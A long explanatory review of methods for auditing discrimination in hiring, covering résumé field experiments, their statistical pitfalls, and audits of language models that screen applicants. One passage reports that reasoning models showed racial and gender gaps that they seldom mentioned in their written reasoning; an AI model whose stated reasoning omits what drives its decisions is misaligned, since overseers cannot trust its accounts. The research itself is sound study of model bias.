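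The calculation assumes that a better résumé adds the same amount of perceived quality in both groups. If employers instead pay less attention to Black applicants' qualifications, as Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded, their callbacks would also rise more slowly with quality, and anyone using the correction would mistake this for a wider spread. A wider spread should weaken the effect of every qualification in the same proportion, which Neumark uses as a partial check. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data pass this check, but the estimates are noisy enough that they could pass even if the assumption were wrong.

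When Neumark applied the correction to that audit, the estimated spread was 1.15 to 1.37 times as large for Black applicants as for white ones. The estimated penalty grew from about 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6. This suggests that the original audit understated discrimination, but the corrected estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way. The difference in spread could also be due to chance.

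Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to ten audits from several countries, all of which had originally found discrimination. The four housing audits still showed discrimination. In the six job audits, just over half of the estimates fell to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. One of these was an apparent 3-point penalty against British immigrants in Canada, which few people would have expected. But an estimate can lose significance only because the correction makes it less precise, so these results weaken the evidence from some job audits without showing that those employers treated everyone equally.

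### Testing a model at every level of quality

The same ambiguity can arise with a language model, which may have learned to treat a good résumé as a less certain sign of ability for one group. Auditors of models can investigate this much more easily, because they can send the same model hundreds of versions of a résumé, from very weak to outstanding, and plot how often it accepts applicants from each group. A fixed penalty shifts one group's curve sideways, while a difference in spread makes the two curves cross. Auditors can also tell the model to accept half of all applicants or only a few (a later section covers how such instructions affect the results).

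Asking for a rating avoids much of the problem, because a wider spread of ratings doesn't by itself change their average. Neumark makes a similar point about audits that record prices, such as quotes for cars. The criticism therefore applies less to the ratings that Gaebler and colleagues collected than to the yes-or-no decisions in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

Even a complete pair of curves can't show why one is flatter. The model might be less certain about the group's unseen quality, or it might give the group's qualifications less weight. Neumark considers gaps caused by unequal spread in unseen quality an artefact of audits, which use a narrower range of résumés than real applicants have. This is reasonable when estimating discrimination across a whole market, where gaps in opposite directions may cancel out. But that does little for an applicant with a strong résumé whose group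 does worse at that level.

### A dislike or a guess

Employers can also have different motives for a real penalty. In taste-based discrimination, a theory developed by the economist Gary Becker, employers dislike dealing with a group and act as if they would give up money to avoid it. In statistical discrimination, employers use group membership to guess at something the résumé doesn't show, rather than acting on dislike. An employer who rejects an immigrant because of an assumption about immigrants' English is discriminating statistically, even if the assumption is true on average.

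An ordinary audit measures the sum of the two:

gap in perceived quality = penalty from dislike + difference in assumed unseen quality.

Neumark and Rich point out that discrimination is illegal in the United States, and apparently in the European Union as well, whether it comes from dislike of a group or from guesses about its members. US regulations require employers to consider people's individual capacities rather than characteristics generally attributed to their group. A court may therefore not need to know the motive. Someone choosing a remedy does, because better information could correct a mistaken guess but would do little about dislike.

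Researchers usually tell them apart by adding information to the application. If the gap comes from a guess about language skills, evidence of fluent English should shrink it. Oreopoulos tried this in Canada and in many cases did not find the pattern that statistical discrimination would produce. Yet employers said in a survey that they had used names and foreign experience as signs of language problems. Ewens and colleagues tested American landlords and found results that fit statistical discrimination better. The cause of the gap therefore probably differs between markets.

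A taste is the more obvious candidate for a value, because the employer gives something up for it. A guess is a belief, which an employer might gladly drop when shown better evidence. But an employer who acts on the guess also reveals a priority, by putting a quick prediction ahead of judging the applicant as an individual.

A model has no income to give up, so the nearest equivalent an auditor can look for is the model passing over the better applicant. If this happens even when the prompt already contains everything that race might help to predict, a guess based on race becomes a less plausible explanation. The gap contradicts a statement that race should not affect hiring whether it comes from a guess or a taste, but it contradicts a statement that the model has nothing against any group only if it resembles a taste.

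### How much should a decision depend on the trait?

Some details that differ between groups are relevant. A patient's neighbourhood may differ by race and also help predict illness, so a model that responds to it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured how much such details influence a model and compared that with the influence the evidence warrants.

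The researchers invented patients described by numbers and had four language models choose which of two to treat first. Some of the numbers always predicted a patient's risk. Others, called proxies, tended to be higher in one of two groups, which the prompts never mentioned. The researchers controlled how strongly the proxies predicted risk. They then changed one patient's proxies to the values that patient would have had in the other group, and measured how much this changed the probability that the model chose the patient. For comparison, they fitted a simple statistical model, a Bayesian linear regression, to the same 80 example patients that were in the language model's prompt.

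When the proxies predicted nothing, they had no effect on the regression on average, but they shifted the language models' choices by 21 to 29 percentage points. As the proxies became more informative, their effect on the regression rose to 23 points, while their effect on the language models hardly changed. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the shift was 24 points when it should have been zero and 21 points when it should have been about 23. An audit that measured only the shift would have produced nearly the same result in both cases, although the model was badly wrong in the first and about right in the second.

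Models can also rely on proxies too little. In a version without example patients, the researchers made the proxies informative and gave them names related to neighbourhoods and jobs instead of biomarkers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on them about 10 to 12 points less than the true risk formula warranted. The name of one proxy, a community health index, suggested that higher values meant less need, so the model may have interpreted the label sensibly rather than avoided a sensitive subject.

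Part of the excess reliance came from how the proxies were labelled, not from the groups. The researchers showed the same uninformative proxies either as "level 1" to "level 4" or as arbitrary two-letter codes. With Qwen3.7-max, the levels shifted choices by 27 points and the codes by 10. The other three models also relied more on the levels, although for DeepSeek the difference could have been due to chance. The models seem to treat a higher level as a sign of greater need, which favours whichever group has higher numbers. An auditor could easily mistake this for an attitude toward the group.

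The comparison depends on knowing what predicts the outcome. Wu and Xiao knew this because they had invented the patients, but someone auditing hiring rarely has a trustworthy measure of who would have done the job well. Wu and Xiao also leave open whether using a predictive detail is fair or lawful. In a standard résumé audit, the researcher settles that question in advance by deciding that race should have no influence.

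An average gap can also combine tendencies that point in opposite directions. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models judged reports from sources who were right 80 per cent of the time. One model configuration declined to assess the report 46 per cent of the time when the prompt described the source as Black, and 9 per cent of the time when it described the source as white. When it did assess the report, it trusted the Black source slightly more, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. Counting a declined report as a coin toss, or 0.5, gives these averages:

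Black source: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69

White source: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78.

The model often ignored Black sources, but an auditor who saw only the averages would conclude that it treated them as a little less credible.

### Can race change on its own?

All of these calculations treat race as something a researcher can change while everything else stays the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, the legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this is impossible even in principle. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, race is a set of social meanings produced by a history that includes slavery and segregation, and these meanings affect how people interpret everything else about a person.

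Matching two applicants requires a judgement about what would make them equal. For example, a researcher might give a Black applicant and a white applicant the same high school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may not see the two diplomas as the same qualification. The researcher could instead list a mostly white school for both, but the Black applicant would then be unusual, and employers may wonder how they got in. Neumark's correction has the same problem, because it assumes that a qualification adds equally to both groups' perceived quality. Neumark answers that a researcher can hold some of these differences fixed, for instance by controlling for where applicants live.

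Kohler-Hausmann still considers audits valuable, but for a different reason. An audit establishes that treatment differed, but calling the difference discrimination also takes a moral judgement about who ought to be treated alike. If a shopkeeper charges people with freckles more, freckles affect the price, yet few people would consider this the same kind of wrong as racial discrimination. If a man and a woman apply for a job in identical skirts and only the woman gets an offer, people will disagree about whether the employer discriminated. Résumé audits persuade people because nearly everyone agrees that the applicants in them ought to be treated alike.

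*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes two ways to keep the causal approach. Greiner and Rubin propose that an audit changes the employer's perception of an applicant's race, rather than the race itself. Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of parts, some of which a researcher can change separately. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) dispute the first approach, which they describe as the predominant view among researchers. They question whether the effect of perceived race counts as discrimination in the legal sense, and note that this matters because such studies could establish or discredit claims in court.

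An auditor testing a language model can make a narrow, exact causal claim about how often replacing one name with another in a given prompt changes the answer. The auditor can make this claim without assuming that a person could change race and stay otherwise the same. Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies when the auditor goes further and calls the change racial discrimination or says that it contradicts the model's values. The auditor can make that conclusion easier to check by stating which applicants the model should treat alike and why.

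### Disadvantage already on the résumé

A matched pair also leaves out how applicants got their qualifications. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, define direct discrimination as a decision-maker treating people with the same application differently, and systemic discrimination as the disadvantage that earlier discrimination causes through its effect on the application. Total discrimination is the sum of the two, and an ordinary audit measures only the direct part.

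In one experiment, researchers sent job applications to the car-industry firms where Kline and colleagues had found especially large racial gaps. Among applicants with no experience, 25.6 per cent of those with white names and 13.2 per cent of those with Black names got a callback. Among applicants with one previous job, the rates were 31 and 27 per cent. An auditor who tested only experienced applicants would have reported a gap of 4 points and missed that Black applicants have more trouble getting experience.

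A rough calculation shows how much more. Hiring managers told the researchers that about 55 per cent of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer, and the typical area had eight openings. If a beginner applies for all eight and each application has an independent chance, the probability of getting at least one offer is

White applicant: 1 − (1 − 0.256 × 0.55)⁸ = 70 per cent

Black applicant: 1 − (1 − 0.132 × 0.55)⁸ = 45 per cent.

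Accounting for this difference, Bohren and colleagues estimate that total discrimination in the second round of hiring was nearly twice the direct part. The systemic part is smaller when there are very few openings, because hardly anyone gains experience, and when there are very many, because nearly everyone does.

In another experiment, a language model was the source of the disadvantage. The researchers gave it identical résumés under male and female names, and it wrote different recommendation letters for men and women. They then showed applications to 296 hiring managers. When a man and a woman had the same letter, originally written for a man, the managers rated them about equally. When the woman had a letter written for a woman, the managers rated her chance of moving to the next stage about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. An audit of the managers alone would have found almost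 nothing wrong. A check of the letters for commonly suspected differences in wording, such as fewer mentions of leadership, would also have missed most of the problem, because those differences explained very little of the gap.

Earlier discrimination doesn't always lead to systemic discrimination. Bohren and colleagues note that an employer who knows a group has been denied internships can give internships less weight for that group. Estimates of systemic discrimination also depend on which earlier decisions the researcher includes. A screening model can have a callback gap of zero and still pass on every disadvantage already in the résumés. That behavior would be consistent with a promise to ignore race, but not with a promise to make up for unequal opportunities.

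## What have audits of language models found?

Most recent audits find that language models treat matched applicants nearly alike whatever their race or gender, and that the small remaining gaps tend to favour women and Black applicants. Most audits of American employers, by contrast, have found bias against Black applicants. The first audits of models gave conflicting results on which groups the models favoured.

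### Early audits disagreed

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or make a job offer. Yes was always the better outcome for that person. The researchers filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts, and wrote a second version that signalled race and gender through names.

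When prompts stated race, gender and age explicitly, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial gaps were much smaller when names indicated race instead, and the gap for Black names could have been due to chance. Telling Claude that discrimination was illegal removed most of the gaps.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) adapted 65 of these scenarios for two models newer than Claude 2.0, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. Both favoured Black people, even when told not to discriminate. The researchers also compared each answer with the model's answer to the same scenario without race or gender. The instruction moved answers further from these blind answers. For GPT-4.1, the average distance rose from 3.85 to 4.85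 on a log-odds scale, where an increase of 1 raises a 50 per cent chance of a yes to 73 per cent. An instruction can therefore shrink the average gap between groups while distorting individual decisions more.

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, found small penalties for minority applicants instead. They gave GPT-3.5 one résumé for each of ten occupations, varied the name on it across 32 names, and asked for scores from 1 to 100. White names received overall ratings about one point higher than Black, Hispanic and Asian names, but the researchers found no significant effect of race on scores for how likely the model was to interview or hire the applicant.

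Stereotypes were easier to see when GPT-3.5 wrote the résumés itself. From little more than a name, it gave women about 16 months less work experience than men. It also put education and jobs in Asia on 15 of the 80 résumés for Asian names, and on none of those for White or Black names.

In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, for instance in negotiations over a car. Across 42 prompts and 40 names, the advice tended to disadvantage people with Black or female names. Most of the gap disappeared when the prompt included a relevant number for the model to start from. Without one, the model had to invent a figure, and the name was one of the few details it could use.

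Vohra and Ravikiran point out that these early audits differ in their models, materials, cues and measures all at once, so comparing them can't show which choice caused the disagreement.

### Real applications for teaching jobs

Invented résumés may lack the detail and untidiness of real ones. In the 2024 preprint *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, obtained through a public records request. They used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview, and transcribed the interviews.

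The researchers made eight versions of each applicant, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, replaced the college with one of three large Texas universities, and removed other clues to race or gender, such as a mention of a husband. They took 20 full names for each group from North Carolina voter records. They gave the model the job description, résumé and interview, and it summarised the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, then gave ratings from 1 to 5, the last of which was for whether to hire the applicant.

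The preprint covers eight models, and the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers eleven, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models generally rated women slightly above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly above White ones. If an employer hired everyone above a given rating, these gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points. The change would be largest at the strictest cut-off.

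The researchers then varied the test, using GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, dropped the request for a summary and added official guidance against discrimination. They also replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia to check whether the model was matching teachers to a diverse student body. The pattern persisted in every version.

Most models rarely failed to give a usable rating, but Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, failed about a quarter of the time, and 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for White ones. An auditor who analysed only the usable ratings would miss that difference, even though an employer might drop applicants who have no rating.

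Gaebler and colleagues also explain how a model could pass their audit and still discriminate. If a program deleted names and pronouns before rating applicants, changing the name couldn't change the rating, so the audit would find no gap. But when the researchers removed such details from the real applications, a statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender from the remaining text, and the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. Those differences might reflect applicants' qualifications, or the language model might be responding to other signs of race and gender. An audit that changes only names can't distinguish between these explanations.

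### The same test for fourteen models

Gao and colleagues gave all fourteen models the same prompts, which makes the models easier to compare. The table lists the models roughly in order of release, with the share of applicants each accepted in the race test. Positive gaps favour White applicants or men, and negative gaps favour Black applicants or women. Asterisks mark statistically significant gaps.

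| Model | Accepted | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
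| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40* | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White applicants or men. Nine of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured Black applicants, although the results for Gemini and Grok are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender.

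The gaps are small. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap, made the same decision for both applicants in 85 per cent of pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap almost equals the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues found among large employers, but this is probably a coincidence, because the model accepted 91 per cent of applicants while the employers contacted about a quarter.

### Has the direction reversed?

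Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models, GPT-3.5, dates from 2023. Other audits of that model have had conflicting results. Armstrong and colleagues found that it rated White names higher, as Gao and colleagues did, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured minority applicants and women. The two audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and their tasks differed. Since GPT-3.5 didn't favour White applicants in every audit, part of the apparent reversal could come from the task.

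Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring Black applicants tend to favour women, and suggest that a single mechanism in post-training causes both preferences. The correlation is about 0.31 across the thirteen models with both results, but falls to about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured women and showed no clear racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had a large racial gap and a modest gender gap. The twelve newer models therefore show no sign of a common mechanism, though they are too few to rule one out.

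The researchers also suggest that models have recently become more neutral as post-training has improved. OpenAI's models fit this account, since their racial gap went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black applicants, so the trend at OpenAI may not hold for other companies.

The prompts were also much simpler than a real screening task because they did not describe the work or the skills it required. With so little to match against the applicant's profile, a model may give more weight to a name, or it may give it less weight and rely on obvious facts such as education.

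Gao and colleagues turned off the hidden reasoning of GPT-5.4-mini, so its near-zero gaps may not apply when it reasons before answering. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues gave real job descriptions and professional résumés to seven other models that wrote out their reasoning, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Every racial or gender gap they list for hiring favoured Black applicants or women, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. These figures are not averages across all tests, because they list only significant gaps that the models seldom mentioned in their reasoning. Still, the gaps show that written reasoning doesn't reliably prevent such differences in treatment.

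### Race and gender together

An and colleagues (2025) had leading models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés, as they describe in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. The models scored female candidates higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, these differences would change the chance of acceptance by about 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

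Gao and colleagues created applicants from all four groups but reported the effects of race and gender separately. The small racial gaps they found could therefore combine a penalty for Black men with an offsetting preference for Black women.

### Choosing between two people

A model that assesses applicants one at a time can accept both members of a pair. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) instead made twenty models choose between two people. Twelve scenarios offered something desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a donated organ, and twelve involved something undesirable, such as a layoff, an eviction or an arrest. The two people had different documents, and Rozado ran every pair twice, swapping the gender labels the second time.

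In the desirable scenarios, the models chose the woman 56.4 per cent of the time. A model that judged only the documents would pick the same one in both runs, and so would choose one woman and one man. The share of women chosen therefore depends on how often a model picks the same gender twice:

share of women = 50% + (pairs where it picks the woman twice − pairs where it picks the man twice) / 2.

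A share of 56.4 per cent means that the proportion of pairs in which the model picked the woman twice was 12.8 percentage points higher than the proportion in which it picked the man twice. This gap is larger than any in the table above, but the tests aren't directly comparable, because in a forced choice even a slight preference can decide who is picked.

The preference for women almost disappeared in the undesirable scenarios, where the models chose the man 51.3 per cent of the time. If the models generally favoured women, they should have chosen men for layoffs and evictions much more often than that. They may have favoured women but also had a slight tendency to name the woman whatever the question. The two tendencies would add up when being chosen was good and partly cancel out when it was bad.

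Race made very little difference. When race was labelled explicitly, the models chose white people slightly less often for desirable outcomes, but the difference disappeared when only names indicated race. Rozado used the 200 most common first and last names in each group, and many common names among Black Americans are also common among white Americans, so the models may often have been unable to infer race from the names. The order of the two people mattered more than race or gender. In the gender tests with desirable outcomes, the models chose the first person 57.2 per cent of the time.

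### Attempts to provoke bias

A small gap under one prompt doesn't rule out a larger gap under another. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports an audit of three current models that included deliberate attempts to make them discriminate, using weaker candidates, more casual instructions and language about fitting into a company's culture. Racial and gender bias stayed very small throughout. The models also responded to real differences in candidate quality, so they were at least using the content of the résumés, but this doesn't show that the audit could have detected a small racial gap.

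The models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, which could look like a preference for older people, but most of this preference came from how the researchers had built the résumés. A modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. The one open model in the audit also reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which stated each candidate's race, found that the wording of a job advertisement had larger effects than those in *Minimal But Conditional*. When the advertisement used inclusive language, most models scored non-white candidates higher than white ones, by up to 2.03 points for Gemma 3. When it used coded language about cultural fit, Mistral scored non-white candidates 1.27 points lower. A company could therefore get opposite racial gaps from the same kind of model by changing the style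 of its advertisements. The explicit racial labels may explain the larger effects, since labels also produced stronger effects for Tamkin and colleagues.

### Other countries and other traits

Nearly all of these audits concern American applicants, but *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese hiring context. All five scored female-named candidates higher on average than identical male-named ones, although the difference for Llama 3.3 70B could have been due to chance. The average gap was 0.16 points, and differences within pairs typically varied by about 0.74 points around that average, so in any one case gender mattered less than other variation in the scores.

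Armstrong and colleagues describe an earlier audit by Lippens, who wrote to GPT in Dutch about jobs in the Netherlands. Lippens found no overall gender gap, but the model was less willing to interview applicants with non-Dutch names. These included white American names as well as Arab, Asian and Black American ones, so the model may have been responding to foreignness more than to race. An American audit whose applicants all seem local would not detect this.

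*Biases in the Blind Spot* found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion, and that QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish. Religion should not affect a loan, but Spanish could be a real qualification for some jobs. Age is harder to judge across a mixed set of decisions like the one Tamkin and colleagues used, because it may legitimately affect who gets an organ transplant but not who gets a refund.

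### Did post-training overcorrect?

Several researchers suspect that post-training caused the preference for women and minorities. Tamkin and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model trained to avoid racism and sexism could learn to favour certain groups instead of treating everyone alike. They also suggested that the people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter. Gaebler and colleagues consider post-training a likely cause, as do Gao and colleagues, but their audits couldn't test this. Rozado notes that the preference could also come from the text that models first learn from, or from training examples written by earlier models.

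The most direct test so far, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), compares ten open models before and after post-training, all from developers who had released both versions. Each prompt contained a job advertisement and two worker profiles, and the model chose which worker to call back. The researchers changed the name and graduation date on one profile to signal race, gender and age. They ran each prompt 20 times, reversing the order of the profiles in half the runs.

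Post-training shifted callbacks by 1.5 percentage points towards Black applicants, 1.1 points towards women and 3.6 points away from older applicants. The shifts for race and gender fit the overcorrection hypothesis and are about as large as many of the gaps Gao and colleagues found. The shift against older applicants doesn't fit a general tendency to favour disadvantaged groups. It could fit a narrower version of the hypothesis, if developers train models against racism and sexism but pay little attention to age.

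The age result has another possible explanation. The researchers signalled age only through the graduation date, so an older applicant may have seemed to have the same work history as a younger one but many more unexplained years since graduating. A model that had become better at reading résumés might count those years against the applicant.

Post-training did make the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and previous jobs matched the advertisement, which also makes the results for race and gender harder to interpret. Before post-training, a model is poor at following instructions and may choose almost at random, so any bias has little room to appear. Post-training could then strengthen a preference that the model already had. Overcorrection requires a model that favoured white applicants or men to start favouring Black applicants or women. An average shift of 1.5 points across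 ten models doesn't establish that this happened in any of them.

Bone and colleagues traced the age penalty further with Olmo, a model whose developer also publishes versions from partway through post-training. The penalty grew during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. The model's ability to match applicants to jobs also improved most during this stage, so a developer who skipped this stage to avoid the penalty would lose much of that ability.

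Post-training also made the ten models agree with one another more often. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, and reached 21.7 per cent in the worst-affected demographic group. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied greatly between employers, so an applicant rejected by a biased employer could apply to another. If many employers use models with the same bias, applying elsewhere helps less.

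*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) tracks how post-training changes the gender a model gives a worker in a story when the prompt doesn't specify one. Compared with the original model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times as high after training on preferences between answers, and 3.14 times as high after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. That final stage usually involves subjects such as mathematics and coding, so it seems unlikely that lessons about sexism caused the last increase.

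The stereotypes about occupations remained. Suppose the original model writes 20 per cent of engineers and 70 per cent of nurses as women. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises these figures to 44 and 88 per cent. Many more engineers are now women, but the model still strongly associates nursing with women. If something similar happens in hiring, post-training could add a general preference for women on top of the old stereotypes. An audit could miss both if it measured only the average gender gap, which might be near zero.

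A stronger test of overcorrection would be to train two copies of the same model, with only one trained on the examples meant to prevent racism and sexism. If only that copy favoured Black applicants and women, the examples would be the likely cause. Researchers could also add examples about age discrimination and check whether the model went from penalising older applicants to favouring them. They can try both tests on open models, but for most commercial models only the developers have the original versions and the training data.

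## How is a difference told from chance?

A model that ignored names could still favour one group slightly if its answers varied by chance. Before calling a gap real, auditors need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in most of the 24,024 pairs, and those pairs can't show which group it favours. If the researchers had added 10,000 pairs of applicants so weak that the model rejected everyone, the gap in percentage points would have shrunk, because it is an average over all pairs, but the evidence that the model prefers White names would have been just as strong.

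All of that evidence comes from the 1,396 discordant pairs, of which 953 favoured the White name and 443 the Black name. If names made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so about 698 would favour the White name, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual count was 255 higher, a difference of nearly 14 standard deviations.

McNemar's test turns the same comparison into a single number. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of discordant pairs that favour each group, then

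χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one time in twenty. Subtracting 1 makes the test stricter. The subtraction hardly matters here, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that in small samples it makes real differences considerably harder to detect.

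A model can have many discordant pairs and no gap if the pairs split about evenly. GPT-oss-120b had 2,803, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but they split 1,382 to 1,421, which gives a test statistic of only 0.5. Gemma-4-31B had just 547, but they split 193 to 354 in favour of the Black name, which gives 47.

### Four pairs per job and fourteen models

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues wrote four pairs for each advertisement, and a model that prefers one group for a particular job might do so in all four. If it always did, four pairs would provide no more information than one.

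To allow for this, the researchers drew 6,006 advertisements at random from their list of 6,006, so that some came up several times and others not at all. They kept each advertisement's four pairs together, recalculated the gap and repeated this 2,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating all the pairs as independent gives almost exactly the same interval, so clustering barely mattered in this audit. Clustering matters much more when researchers run a handful of cases many times.

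Testing many models creates a different problem. At the usual threshold, a test wrongly flags one fair model in twenty. If all fourteen models were fair and their results were independent, the chance of flagging at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51 per cent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Each model's result then counts as significant only if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, is below 0.0036. The racial gap had a p-value of 0.019 for Grok-4.1-fast and 0.041 for Gemini-2.5-flash, so neither was significant after correction.

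Holm's procedure is a little less strict because it applies the Bonferroni threshold only to the smallest p-value and gradually looser ones to the rest. Other researchers limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, as Kline and colleagues did with their 108 firms. All these corrections depend on how many tests the researcher counts together, so *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models in Iraq, requires researchers to declare those groups of tests in advance.

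### How many pairs are enough?

The power of an audit is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size. Researchers calculate it by assuming the gap exists and working out how often their test would give a significant result. Brauer and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that the Milwaukee employer survey was too small.

For 80 per cent power at the usual threshold, a paired audit needs roughly

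pairs = 7.85 × share of discordant pairs / gap².

If 5.8 per cent of pairs are discordant, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, detecting a gap of 1 percentage point takes 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.01², or about 4,550 pairs. About 264 of those would be discordant, and the auditor would have to distinguish a split of 155 to 109 from an even one. Detecting a gap of half a point would take four times as many pairs.

*Qistas* points out that the auditor doesn't control how many pairs turn out to be discordant. The same 1-point gap would take about 1,800 pairs with Gemma-4-31B and 9,200 with GPT-oss-120b, so a small pilot is worth running first. Clustering raises the number further, by a factor of

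1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of pairs per advertisement and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With four pairs and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, and the 4,550 pairs become about 5,900.

### When the answer changes but the prompt doesn't

Some discordant pairs would occur even if the names were the same, because a model may change its answer when it gets the same prompt twice. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens with a clinical agent, a model that handles a patient's case in several steps. They invented 16 patients and ran each case ten times, unchanged. In each run, the agent made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs form 45 pairs, which gives 4,320 comparisons across all patients and decisions. The decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7 per cent.

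This noise floor was 2.2 per cent for moving a patient to intensive care but 17.9 per cent for urging caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for the drug decision, so some of that disagreement may come from a vague question. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent, with no clear relation to the model's size or maker. An auditor therefore can't rely on a noise floor measured in another study.

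Many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which a decision changes when only the trait changes. Like gross adverse treatment in housing tests, it includes changes due to chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision, on average

flip rate = noise floor + (difference in probability)²,

where the noise floor is the average for the two versions of the case. Suppose a model admits a white patient 50 per cent of the time and an identical Black patient 60 per cent of the time. Two runs for the white patient will disagree 50 per cent of the time, and two for the Black patient 48 per cent, so the floor is 49 per cent. One run for each will disagree 50 per cent of the time. A ten-point difference in treatment has raised the flip rate by a single point, which an auditor could easily dismiss as noise.

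McNemar's test is much better at detecting such a difference because it accounts for the direction of each change. It can still miss a model that favours Black patients in some cases and white patients in others.

In a pilot with four patients, repeating the same prompt changed 5 of 24 decisions. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24. Without the repeated runs, those six changes might have looked like bias. The researchers later found that they had reworded one step of the baseline prompt, so the comparison was not fully controlled.

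Setting the temperature to zero helps but is not always enough. It removed all inconsistency in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. A model on a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3 per cent of comparisons. Such services process many users' requests together, and the grouping can cause tiny differences in rounding that change a close decision. Gao and colleagues also used commercial services, so some of their discordant pairs may be noise. Noise would make a real gap harder to detect, but it wouldn't systematically create one.

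### Six groups and two runs

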